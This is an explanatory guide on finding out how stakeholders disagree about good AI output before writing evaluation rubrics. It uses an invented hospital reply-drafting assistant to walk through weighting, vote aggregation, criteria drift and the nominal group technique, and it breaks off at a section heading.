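# Finding out how stakeholders disagree about good AI output before writing evaluation criteria

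## What evaluation criteria are and why people disagree about good output

Evaluation criteria are the stated qualities by which people judge an AI system's output. They matter most for tasks that have no answer key. A program passes or fails its tests, but a summary, a piece of advice or a letter can be good in several ways, and the people who depend on it often disagree about which of those ways matter most. Whoever writes the criteria takes a position on that question, sometimes without noticing. Several older methods, including structured meetings and anonymous questionnaires sent out in rounds, reveal these disagreements before anyone writes the criteria.

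An *output* is whatever the system produces for one input, such as an answer or a draft. A *criterion* is one stated quality by which someone judges an output, such as "under 120 words". A *rubric* is a written set of criteria, with or without weights, that people or software use to score outputs. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the word comes from education and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply is under 120 words. An analytic rubric might instead ask how concise the reply is from 1 to 5, which leaves much more to the scorer's judgment.

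### A hospital assistant and twelve people

Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages, and a staff member checks each draft before it is sent. One patient writes that her new blood pressure tablets make her dizzy when she stands up, and asks whether to stop taking them. The assistant can write a short draft (70 words) telling her not to stop before speaking to the clinic, to stand up slowly, and to expect a phone call that day. It can also write a full draft (220 words) that gives the same advice, explains the dizziness, and lists the readings she should take at home and the symptoms that mean she needs urgent care.

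The hospital asks four patients, four nurses and four doctors which kind of draft is better. The patients and nurses mostly want short replies, while the doctors want full ones. All twelve are *stakeholders*, meaning people who will use the system, be affected by its outputs or answer for them. Each group deals with the replies differently. A patient has to read the reply, a nurse takes the call when someone misreads it, and a doctor may have to explain what it left out. The cause of a disagreement could be anything from understanding a word differently to wanting conflicting things. The hospital and its figures are made up, and later sections return to the same twelve people.

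### From an opinion to a training signal

"Replies should be short" starts out as a fairly common opinion that a nurse, for example, might hold. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of how researchers use language models to grade medical AI, groups conciseness with clarity and readability as one of eight types of criteria in the work it covers.

Before anyone can score outputs against the nurse's remark, someone has to turn it into a criterion. That takes decisions the nurse never made, such as whether the limit is 120 words or 80, whether the greeting counts, and whether the same limit holds for a patient who asks three questions at once. A different wording, such as "contains nothing the patient did not ask about", would also fit the remark but give different results, because a 100-word reply could meet a 120-word limit and still fail this criterion. Two nurses who agree that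 replies should be short might disagree about which criterion to use.

Next comes the score. A few lines of code can count words, but a criterion such as "the advice is medically correct" needs a reader. That reader may be a *rater*, a person who labels or scores particular outputs, or a *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's outputs against a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way of turning the separate results into one number:

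r(x, y) = w₁ · s(c₁, x, y) + w₂ · s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K · s(c_K, x, y)

Here x is the input (the patient's message), y is the output (the draft reply), c₁ to c_K are the criteria, s is the score on one criterion, and each w is the weight of one criterion. Suppose the hospital's rubric has three criteria, each scored 1 if the draft meets it and 0 if it does not.

| Criterion | Weight | Short draft | Full draft |
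|---|---|---|---|
| The advice is medically correct | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The reply is under 120 words | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| The reply lists the symptoms that need urgent care | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted score | | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The short draft scores higher. Swapping the last two weights would put the full draft ahead by the same margin, with the drafts and criteria unchanged. Most of the disagreement between the doctors and everyone else is now about which of the last two criteria should get a weight of 0.3 and which should get 0.2.

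The scoring scheme can matter as much as the weights. In the rubric tools that Microsoft described in November 2026 for its Foundry platform, a team can have a judge model rate each criterion from 1 to 5, with optional weights from 1 to 10. The software then converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The team can instead choose a checklist, which requires an output to pass every applicable check. Both of the hospital's drafts would fail a checklist made from the three criteria above.

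A score determines whether a version is released once someone sets a minimum. Developers run a new version of a system on stored inputs and check the results before users see it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says the advantage is that problems and changes in behavior show up before they affect anyone. If the hospital requires an average of 0.75, a version of the assistant that writes drafts like the short one passes with 0.8, and a version that writes drafts like the full one fails with 0.7. The manager who approves the release sees those two averages, which don't show that four doctors would have chosen the version that failed.

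Developers can also use the same score to train the assistant. In reinforcement learning, each output the model produces receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the difficulty as choosing what to reward and how much, and lists answer length as one thing a developer might want to reward besides correctness. In OpenAI's fine-tuning service, a separate grader model can supply the score.

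One family of training methods compares several outputs for the same input. Say the hospital's assistant writes four drafts in answer to the message about dizziness, two short ones that score 0.8 and two full ones that score 0.7. The average is 0.75, so the short drafts are 0.05 above it and the full drafts 0.05 below, and the update favors the short ones. A criterion that began as a nurse's remark now influences the model on every message it trains on, and so do any faults in the criterion's wording. *RubricCraft* (2026) points out that once a rubric serves as a reward, its defects become training targets.

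An opinion can also influence training without anyone writing it down. Developers may show raters pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* on the answers. They then use its scores to train another model. If most raters pick the shorter reply, the reward model will tend to score short replies higher, even though no rubric mentions length. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, worked backwards from reward models at OpenAI to rubrics that would give similar preferences. At an intermediate stage of the search, one rubric gave "Conciseness & Focus" 15 percent of the weight, against 20 percent for accuracy. Later versions dropped most of the explicit weights, so the 15 percent only roughly describes what the reward model had learned and isn't a setting that anyone at OpenAI chose.

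### How widely people use rubrics in 2026

Rubrics are now commonly used to test models. Chen and colleagues list 28 benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing models) that rely on them, in fields that include medicine, law, finance, scientific research and speech. They report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, the medical benchmark.

Use in training is newer. Of the 19 training methods that Shan and Shao list in a table, 17 date from 2025 or 2026. In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek says it stopped using conventional reward models, which return only a number, for tasks whose results are hard to check. Instead, it prepared rubric-guided training data and had the model judge its own outputs during training.

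Writing rubrics by hand is expensive, so developers have also given part of the work to language models. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) built a system that drafts several rubrics for a task, keeps the one that best separates good responses from bad, and then adds and removes criteria. It uses no human preference labels or human annotation of the rubrics.

Everyday product work looks less orderly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) for real users. It found that 74 percent had people check outputs, 52 percent used a judge model and 42 percent used rule-based checks, with many teams combining these methods. Some of the teams using a judge model may not have had a rubric, since a judge model can work from a single line of instruction. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reviews earlier research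 that found proper evaluation mechanisms in only 36.3 percent of cases and metrics chosen ad hoc in 46.5 percent. A hospital that consulted twelve people before writing its criteria would probably be ahead of many software teams.

### Where a disagreement can disappear

Disagreement can be lost as early as when the criteria are written. *MultEval* (Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for groups, reports that criteria for judge models often come from a single person and that most tools for writing them are designed for one author. If one nurse writes the hospital's rubric, it will include the 120-word limit and leave out the doctors' view. Consulting more people does not by itself prevent this. Chiang and colleagues interviewed ten people who had worked on evaluating language models in teams, and found that one dominant stakeholder typically had the final say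 over which criteria were included. One interviewee said of the requirements the team had received, "they just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do".

A vote can hide a disagreement even when everyone takes part. Suppose that for the message about dizziness, all eight patients and nurses choose the short draft and all four doctors choose the full one. The majority label is "short". If the hospital stores only that label, it becomes the *gold label*, the single label that everyone treats as correct for an item, usually made by combining the labels of several raters. The gold label would be "short" whether the twelve split eight to four or all chose the short draft.

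Averages lose the same information in a less obvious way. Suppose the twelve rate the short draft from 1 to 5 instead, and the eight patients and nurses each give it 5 while the four doctors each give it 2. The mean is 4.0, although nobody gave it a 4. The mean would be the same if all twelve had rated it 4, so someone who saw only that number would guess that the whole group was mildly satisfied, when a third of them think the draft is poor.

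Vague wording can leave the disagreement unresolved when scoring begins. If the people writing the rubric cannot agree on a length limit and settle for "the reply is of appropriate length", everyone can accept the wording, but the judge model's scores may then favor one side without anyone having decided that.

### Resolving and preserving

To *resolve* a disagreement is to replace the differing judgments with a single one that all later work uses, regardless of whose it is or how it was chosen. The hospital would resolve its disagreement if it looked at the split, adopted the 120-word limit for all replies, and then scored, released and trained on that basis. It would also resolve it if it sided with the doctors, or if the twelve settled on a limit of 160 words that was nobody's first choice.

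To *preserve* a disagreement is to keep the differing judgments in the rubric, the labels or the reward. The hospital could label the message about dizziness "8 short, 4 full" instead of "short". Its rubric could give every draft two scores, one on the patients' and nurses' criteria and one on the doctors'. Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 evaluation system, LLM-Rubric, that takes a similar approach by modeling how each rater would score an output instead of looking for a single correct score.

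Even if the hospital preserves the disagreement, somebody still has to choose the one reply that the patient with the dizzy spells will get. The two words describe what happens to the judgments before that choice. Both apply only to a disagreement that somebody has found, so the nurse who writes the rubric alone, without hearing from the doctors, has done neither.

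## Choosing participants and sample outputs

Before collecting criteria, the hospital has to decide whom to ask, who will settle disputes, which drafts to show and what to ask about them. These decisions limit which disagreements can come up. If no doctor takes part, for example, there may be nobody to argue for longer replies. Participants who see only calm drafts are also unlikely to object to alarming ones.

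### Listing the groups

A good way to list stakeholders is to follow an output after the system produces it, because many of the people it affects never use the system. A nurse uses a hospital's assistant when checking its draft replies, and a patient reads the result. But a daughter who sorts her father's tablets may also act on a reply addressed to him. A receptionist takes the angry call when a reply said someone would phone and nobody did, and emergency staff treat the patient whose reply left out a warning sign.

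The hospital probably can't invite everyone on such a list. Its twelve participants come from three groups, so it should record that relatives, receptionists and emergency staff were not consulted. If one of those groups later complains, the hospital will know where to start investigating.

Staff are a poor substitute for patients. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,455 people, who preferred AI-written replies to human ones by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. But when the survey disclosed an AI author, satisfaction was lower than for a human author. A doctor guessing on patients' behalf could easily have missed either result. Staff may also be too broad a group. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes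 a study in which nurses were more likely than medical assistants and clinicians to recommend the drafting tool.

The hospital needs participants from each group who resemble the rest of that group. Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that where users need to agree with a system's decisions, the data for evaluating it should represent their preferences. Four patients who volunteered through the hospital's app would probably be comfortable reading on a screen, and might mind a 220-word reply less than other patients would.

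### Recruiting enough people to compare groups

With one patient, one nurse and one doctor, the hospital could not tell a doctor's view from one person's taste. Suppose that one of the three prefers full drafts for reasons that have nothing to do with their job. There is still a one in three chance that this person is the doctor. With two people from each group and two who prefer full drafts, the chance that both are doctors falls to 1 in 15. With four from each group it is 1 in 495, because that is the number of ways to pick four people out of twelve:

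12! / (4! × 8!) = 495

So when all four doctors choose the full draft about dizziness and nobody else does, coincidence is a poor explanation. But the calculation covers only these twelve people. If the hospital's doctors were evenly divided, four picked at random would still all prefer full drafts one time in sixteen. Four people per group is enough to notice a disagreement and ask about it, but estimating how many doctors share the view would take a larger survey.

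People also have to be willing to finish the work. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors. The teaching experts who helped grew tired of repetitive tasks, struggled to write evaluation criteria with little knowledge of AI, and worried that their expertise would go into training data. An invitation should therefore say how long the work takes and whether the hospital will train a model on the answers.

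### Agreeing who has the final say

In that chatbot project, one scholar from the university's teaching center set the requirements, and the other experts joined at certain points. The interviews by Chiang and colleagues suggest that one stakeholder similarly makes the final decisions in many projects, often a developer or project lead. Domain experts tended to join late, because developers wanted the system to work reasonably well before showing it to them. Five of the ten interviewees worked on the same chatbot, so the interviews cover fewer than ten teams.

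Chiang and colleagues then built MultEval, a web tool that lets people test changes to criteria privately before proposing them to the group. They watched four teaching experts use it. Each expert first spent ten minutes alone writing criteria for a teaching chatbot, with 26 questions and answers to look at. The group then had 30 minutes to agree on a shared set, and spent the first ten minutes comparing lists and settling on common vocabulary. This removed duplicates before anyone made a formal proposal. One expert thought the group had reached seven criteria, and that a person working alone would have had two or three.

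The tool lets an administrator accept or reject proposals and delete criteria. When the researchers asked whether the group wanted an administrator, members hesitated, and one said "we're all equal". Shortly after the work began, the others appointed him to the role. Some expected him to decide which criteria went into the final set, but he saw the job as logistical and accepted proposals without reviewing them. Arguably, nobody in the group would have settled a serious dispute.

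The session had no serious disputes, which limits what we can learn from it about mixed groups. The participants were one team from one university, whose members described a shared ethos, and they had only 90 minutes, including introductions and a closing interview. They mostly disagreed about small things, such as how to name criteria. A group of patients, nurses and doctors would have more to disagree about, and some of them would be used to taking instructions from others in the room.

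Chiang and colleagues conclude that tools should not require fixed roles at the start, because people grow more willing to hand over authority as they come to understand the task. That makes sense for routine work such as merging duplicates, but it seems risky for the final decision in a hospital, where a senior doctor might decide only because nobody else claimed the right to. Before the participants start, the hospital should tell them in writing who can accept a criterion, who can block one, and what happens if the twelve remain split. Either one person or a committee can have the final say.

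### What people notice only when they see outputs

The hospital could ask its twelve participants for criteria without showing them any drafts. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, tested how much people leave out this way. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or a tutor, and also gave the task to five language models from 2024. Each participant worked through three scenarios, such as dietary advice for a young woman with Crohn's disease. Participants wrote criteria from the scenario alone for about ten minutes, then read three AI-written answers and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria and adding new ones.

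The experts supplied standards that the scenario did not mention. One dietitian wanted any recommended cereal to contain less than 20 percent of the daily value for added sugar. Lay people asked for plain language, clear layout and food they could afford. The models' criteria mostly restated the request. One criterion from a model was that the answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a term that a dietitian wanted left out.

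The experts' criteria covered different topics after they read sample answers. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable when they worked from the scenario, but they added or revised an average of 4.2 after seeing outputs. Their average for visual formatting rose from zero to 1.4, whereas lay people had raised formatting from the beginning. A hospital that asked its doctors for criteria without showing them drafts might hear a lot about clinical content and almost nothing about length, even though length is what the doctors and nurses disagree about.

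The study is small, and it did not test whether anyone's criteria led to more reliable scores. Later work supports its findings about models. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had judge models choose between two responses in 1,147 pairs, and the judges were 27 percentage points less accurate with model-written rubrics than with human-written ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics models wrote without examples missed much of the fine clinical detail in human-written ones. Newer models may do better. Neither paper compares experts with lay people, so the evidence for a difference between them still comes mainly from the original study's twenty participants.

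In an earlier study, *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine developers to evaluate a model that picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. The researchers' tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria and turned them into automatic checks while the developers marked outputs good or bad. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered what those criteria were as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting change in criteria *criteria drift*.

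Five of the nine developers both added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two developers at first failed any output with an extracted item that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another developer had not considered whether "Nike" was an acceptable answer when the tweet contained "#Nike" until the model gave both versions. One marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad.

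Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine criteria before judging outputs. Their study of nine developers working for up to 40 minutes is weak evidence for such a general claim, and the dietitians' sugar limits show that people can write some precise criteria in advance. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that a rubric written without looking at outputs will need changes. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) studied 15 practitioners using a different tool. These practitioners also made criteria more specific or more general as they worked, and changed some of their own judgments.

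### Choosing the drafts

Participants should therefore see varied outputs, including borderline ones, before anyone settles the criteria. There is no established number of outputs to show. One of the EvalGen developers said that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. This is only an opinion, but the amount is manageable. Twenty drafts averaging 145 words come to 2,900 words, or about 15 minutes of reading, not counting the patients' messages.

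A random sample of the assistant's drafts would be a poor choice on its own. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that AI drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and that clinicians nearly always had to edit them. Participants who saw only long drafts might ask for brevity more strongly than they would after seeing a mixture. The hospital could put together a set like this:

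| Drafts | Number | Reason for including them |
|---|---|---|
| Random drafts from the past month | 8 | They show what the assistant usually writes |
| Drafts of 100 to 140 words | 4 | They fall on both sides of the proposed 120-word limit |
| Drafts that staff discarded or heavily rewrote | 4 | At least one person thought they were inadequate |
| Replies by staff or by another model | 4 | They have strengths and faults that the assistant's drafts may lack |

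The borderline drafts make people say more exactly what they want. Nearly everyone who wants short replies will reject one of 220 words, but a good reply of 125 words makes them decide whether they care about the word count or about how long it takes to find the instruction. Discarded drafts should be easy to find, since staff in one pilot in the systematic review used only 20 percent of the drafts on average. The hospital should remove anything that identifies a patient before other patients read the messages.

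Software can help find variety in a large collection. MultEval converts each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then orders the items so that very different ones come early and near-duplicates come late. This is meant to expose differing interpretations sooner, but the case study did not test whether it does. The method could also miss the most useful pairs. If two drafts were identical except that one told the patient to stop taking the tablets, they would get very similar numbers, but doctors would treat them differently. Someone who knows the work should add such pairs by hand.

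### Whether samples anchor people on the current model's faults

People who see outputs first may write criteria about whatever the current model happens to get wrong, and forget qualities that the samples don't bring to mind. In the comparison of experts and lay people, one dietitian added a rule against recommending the paleo diet and carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended them. Criteria from all the groups also began to converge on features already in the answers, such as bulleted lists. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is real drift or something closer to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

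Some researchers avoid the problem by not showing outputs to the people who write the criteria. For RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues had annotators write each rubric from the instruction alone, to prevent what they call post-hoc bias. They still checked the rubrics against model responses afterwards, so the disagreement is about when to look at outputs, not whether to.

It is probably best for participants to write criteria both before and after they see the assistant's drafts. Each participant first writes criteria from a patient's message alone, and the hospital keeps a copy. Participants then read the drafts and can add or change criteria, but they have to give a reason for deleting an early one. For every later addition, someone asks whether it would still matter if the assistant never repeated the mistake that prompted it. "Does not recommend the paleo diet" might then become "does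 not recommend a diet that is unsafe for this patient", which would also apply to the next model's mistakes. The replies from staff and from another model also help, because they make participants less likely to all react to the habits of one assistant.

Szymanski and colleagues propose instead that experts write criteria before seeing outputs and lay people contribute afterwards, during usability testing. This would save money, but nobody had tried the full workflow when they proposed it. Another drawback for the hospital is that patients would be commenting on a rubric the doctors had already written. All twelve participants should go through both steps.

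None of this removes anchoring completely. How much the remaining anchoring matters depends on how the hospital uses the rubric. A release test for the current assistant can reasonably concentrate on that assistant's faults. If the rubric also supplies a training reward, training will change the model, and criteria that fit the old drafts may be of little use for judging the new ones.

### Planning the revision

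Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because they depend partly on which outputs people have seen. The hospital should set a date for reviewing the rubric before it writes the first version, and bring the review forward if the underlying model or its instructions change. Otherwise a participant who changes their mind in week three has no way to act on it, and may keep grading according to a view they no longer hold, as the developer in the EvalGen study did.

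At a review, the hospital will want to know whether the assistant has changed or people's judgments have. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The average rating barely changed, and the researchers weighted qualities such as originality and clarity about the same both times. Much of the change was individual inconsistency, which is a reason not to rewrite a criterion just because one person's score changed.

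Over longer periods, a whole population can become stricter. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. It looked only at models that had not changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes rating both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. Returning voters became stricter, and later arrivals were stricter from their first recorded vote. Across the whole site, where better models kept arriving, the share ended close to where it began. How often people preferred the stronger model showed no trend in 2024.

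Because the unchanged models shared this rise, the researchers could remove most of it from one model's results by using that month's votes on the others as a reference. A small group can do something simpler by keeping a few old drafts and having people judge them again at each review. Suppose the hospital keeps the short draft about dizziness, which the twelve participants originally gave an average of 4.0. Six months later, they give an average of 3.5 both to that draft and to drafts from a new version of the assistant. The new version looks about as good as the old draft when both are judged on the same day. It looks worse against the original 4.0 because the participants have become harder to please.

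### Phrasing the opening question

The last thing to prepare is the question that participants answer before they see any drafts. Small differences in wording can favor one side. In the comparison of experts and lay people, the prompts included "What specific type of information should be included?" That wording encourages people to list content, which might partly explain why the dietitians wrote nothing about formatting until they had read some answers. In the hospital, the same question would favor the doctors, who want more in each reply, while "How long should a reply be?" would push everyone towards a number.

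A more neutral version would show the message about dizziness and ask, "From your point of view, what would make a reply to this patient good or bad?" A doctor could then mention missing symptoms, and a nurse could mention confused phone calls. All twelve should get the same wording and background information, including whether an AI writes the drafts, because Cavalier and colleagues found that disclosure alone can change how satisfied people are.

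The question should also leave "good" undefined. Kraus and Kroll warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively, and recount a university project that classified violence on television. The researchers worked so hard to get their labelers to agree that they ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series with a lot of fighting. The labels were consistent, but few viewers would have agreed with them. If the hospital told its participants that a good reply is "complete and concise", all twelve lists would probably include both words.

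Participants should know that rough wording is fine. One of the teaching experts using MultEval wondered whether criteria had to be phrased in a certain way, and people who worry about that may leave out things they can't yet phrase well. "I'd have to read it twice" is a usable answer at this stage. The hospital can try the question on two or three colleagues who won't take part, and change it if they ask what it means or if their answers are all about the same thing.

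## Collecting criteria in a meeting: the nominal group technique

The hospital now has twelve participants, a set of drafts and an opening question. A meeting is the quickest way to collect criteria, but in an ordinary meeting the most talkative people would supply most of them. The *nominal group technique* is a structured meeting in which people write ideas alone, share them in turn, clarify them and vote. Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven published it in 1971, and Delbecq, Van de Ven and Gustafson (1975) wrote a book-length guide. The participants are a group mostly in name, because they work on the question individually and the result pools their separate efforts (Bitsch, Ferris and Lee, 2009, *Extension Teams Collecting Industry-Specific Stakeholder Input*).

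### Running the four steps

Dunham (1998), in *Nominal Group Technique*, condenses the 1975 guide into a script that a facilitator can read aloud. McMillan, King and Tully (2016), in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*, give typical times from health research. Combining the two, the hospital's meeting might run like this:

| Step | Time | Who works together | Facilitator's task | Fault it prevents |
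|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent writing | 5 to 20 minutes | Each person alone | Read out the question and keep the room quiet | The first speaker sets the subject for everyone |
| Sharing in turn | Up to 30 minutes | Three tables of four | Take one idea at a time, write it down word for word and allow no debate | Talkative people fill the list |
| Clarification | Up to 30 minutes | All twelve | Give every item some time, without steering | People vote on words they understand differently |
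| Private ranking | About 10 minutes | Each person alone | Collect the votes and add up the points | People vote the way a senior colleague does |

Twelve people are too many for one table. Dunham suggests five to nine, and McMillan and colleagues cite a recommended maximum of seven, although some studies have used up to fourteen. Time is one reason for a limit. If twelve people have five ideas each, and each idea takes a minute to say and write down, sharing takes an hour. With three tables of four working at once, it takes 20 minutes.

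Participants could write their first list at home, then use the quiet time in the meeting to revise it after seeing the sample drafts. Dunham's script has participants write a few words per idea without looking at each other's sheets.

The facilitator at each table then asks one person for one idea, moves to the next person, and keeps going round until nobody has anything new. Anyone can pass and rejoin later. If a patient says "I'd have to read it twice", those words go on the chart rather than a paraphrase such as "readability". *Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* (2026) quotes the inventors' view that this "rather mechanical format" has everyone participating by the second or third round, and reports a similar pattern in its own sessions.

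During clarification, people explain what the items mean. A doctor who wrote "complete" may mean the reply lists every warning sign, while a patient may think it means the reply answers every question. Dunham's script lets anyone explain an item, not only the person who proposed it, so a patient doesn't have to defend an idea in front of four doctors.

To rank the items, each person copies the five they consider most important onto separate cards. They write 5 on the most important card and 1 on the least important. Of the three cards left, they write 4 on the most important. They then write 2 on the less important of the last two and 3 on the other. Picking the most or least important card at each step is easier than sorting all five at once.

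These times add up to 75 to 90 minutes, but *Challenges for first contact physiotherapists' managing sickness absence* gives 1.5 to 6 hours as the usual range for a meeting.

### Equal totals that hide a split

Each of the twelve participants has 15 points to give. Suppose "Brief" gets 5 points each from all four patients and two of the nurses, and none from anyone else. "Plain language" gets 3 points each from six people and 2 points each from the other six.

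| | Brief | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 6 × 5 = 30 | 6 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 30 |
| Mean per person | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Patients' points | 20 | 8 to 12 |
| Nurses' points | 10 | 8 to 12 |
| Doctors' points | 0 | 8 to 12 |

The two criteria have the same total, but everyone thinks plain language matters somewhat, whereas half the room puts brevity first and the other half leaves it out of the top five. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their mean, is five times as large for "Brief". The hospital can use it to detect disagreement, but needs the points from each group to see who disagrees with whom. For "Brief", these range from the maximum of 20 among the patients to zero among the doctors.

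Following Dunham's instructions would lose that information, because the leader puts all the cards in one pile and shuffles them before anyone reads out the scores. Shuffling protects privacy, and it does no harm if the group only wants a list of priorities. The hospital could instead give each group cards of a different color, still without names. This would weaken privacy, since a group's total of 20 or zero reveals how all four members voted, so participants should know about the colors beforehand.

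A score of zero can also mean different things. All four nurses preferred the short draft about dizziness, yet two gave "Brief" no points, perhaps because they could think of five things that mattered more. A doctor who gave it no points might have had the same reason, or might think short replies are dangerous. Ranking by importance gives people no way to vote against a criterion. One remedy is to let them put a cross beside any item they think would make replies worse.

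A recent rubric for written reports has a similar tie. In *Developing Quality of Medication Error Reports (QoMER)*, Monshi, Jalal and colleagues (2026) brought together 11 pharmacists, nurses and doctors in England to decide what makes a good report of a medication error. The group produced 32 ideas and ended with nine criteria, which ten of the members then weighted from 1 to 5. Two criteria had the same mean weight of 3.20: separating actual from potential harm, and naming the person reporting and their role. Members disagreed more about the second. Its weights had a standard deviation of 1.69, compared with 1.23 for the first, and the middle half of them ran from 1.5 to 4.75, compared with 3 to 3.75. The paper includes these figures, but the scoring system uses only the means, so both criteria count equally.

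### When merging duplicates removes a difference

Twelve people will propose many similar items, and somebody has to combine them before the vote. If the combined items differ in meaning, the vote can show agreement that doesn't exist. Suppose the chart includes "brief", "gets to the point" and "nothing I didn't ask about". Merging them into "concise" would save time, and most people would accept the word, but a 220-word reply that opens with "do not stop taking the tablets" gets to the point without being brief. A doctor could give "concise" 5 points with that reply in mind, and a patient could do the same while thinking of a 70-word reply.

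The published procedures offer some protection against merging ideas that differ. Dunham's script includes an instruction to offer an idea even if a similar one is already on the chart, as long as the new one has a different emphasis. McMillan and colleagues say that similar ideas should be grouped only when all participants agree. Agreement is a weak safeguard, though, because people may agree to a merger only because they haven't noticed that they mean different things. A better check is whether anyone can describe a reply that would meet one criterion and fail the other. If so, the two should stay separate.

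Keeping every item separate can also distort the scores. A patient who cares only about length could give 5 points to "brief" and 4 to "under 120 words", putting 9 of their 15 points on what is really one criterion. If the items were merged, they could give it at most 5. The number of near-duplicates on the chart therefore affects how important a quality looks. The hospital should keep the original wordings under each merged item so that it can check the merges later.

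The problem grows when one list combines items from several meetings. Bitsch and colleagues held seven sessions with dairy farmers and the businesses that serve them in Michigan, using a procedure based partly on the nominal group technique. Participants rated 722 items across the sessions. Because the items' level of detail varied between sessions, the researchers could not average the ratings, and used their own judgment to cut the list to 114. The issues they published had come up in more than two meetings. That threshold is sensible for planning a statewide program, but in the hospital a similar rule could remove a criterion that only the doctors had raised. Bitsch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no statistical measure of how priorities differed between stakeholder groups.

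### Status and the effect of discussion

The hospital's patients, nurses and doctors should sit at separate tables for the first two steps. McMillan and colleagues warn that people with less power may feel unable to contradict someone more powerful, and say that organizers therefore usually run separate meetings for people of different standing. Bitsch and colleagues similarly put farm owners and their herd workers in different subgroups when they could. Telling participants that there are "no status differences between us in this particular meeting", as Dunham's opening speech does, may not convince a patient whose own doctor is in the room.

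Some organizers do mix the groups. *Selection by a panel of clinicians and family representatives* describes a panel that chose which complications hospitals should monitor after children's heart surgery. Each member first spoke without interruption, and a secret ballot let them disagree privately. The organizers also kept the question of what mattered separate from what hospitals could measure. Otherwise, the clinicians could have used their technical knowledge to argue for the items they wanted. The hospital faces the same risk if someone objects that a judge model couldn't score a patient's criterion. That objection can wait until after the vote.

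Private ranking keeps others from seeing a person's votes, but the discussion beforehand can still change how that person votes. Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, tested this with students proposing ways to improve campus parking. He used a version of the technique with two votes, one before the discussion and one after. A first group of 41 students went through the exercise normally. Later that day, a second group of 28 did the same, but two of the students were secretly working with the facilitator.

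After the second group's first vote, the facilitator picked two ideas with average scores, ranked fifth and sixth. The two confederates criticized them during the discussion, while two timekeepers recorded how long people spoke for and against every idea. In the final vote, the two ideas fell to eighth and ninth. Across all the ideas, each minute of favorable discussion was associated with a gain of 3.06 points on average, and each minute of unfavorable discussion with a loss of 4.66.

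The experiment supports a more modest claim than Burton's conclusion that even the slightest negative discussion can significantly influence the result. Two people deliberately attacked two ideas, which is more than a passing remark, and a loss of 4.66 points is slightly less than one person's top vote in a group of 28. The averages per minute don't establish cause, since people probably spend longer criticizing ideas that were already losing support. Some of the criticism may have been right, giving voters good reason to change their minds. Burton also acknowledges that this was a single experiment. Still, both targeted ideas dropped three places, and the critics were fellow students with no special authority. A senior doctor who says that short replies get patients hurt could well have a larger effect.

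Burton suggests that groups might drop the discussion, especially when senior people or experts are present. The hospital would then vote on words like "complete" without finding out what people mean by them. It makes more sense to limit the first discussion to questions about meaning, hold a private vote, and then let people argue for and against the items and vote again. The hospital should keep both sets of scores. If the nurses' points for "Brief" fall from 10 to 2 after a doctor speaks, someone can ask the nurses privately whether the doctor persuaded them or they just didn't want to disagree.

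### Recent uses

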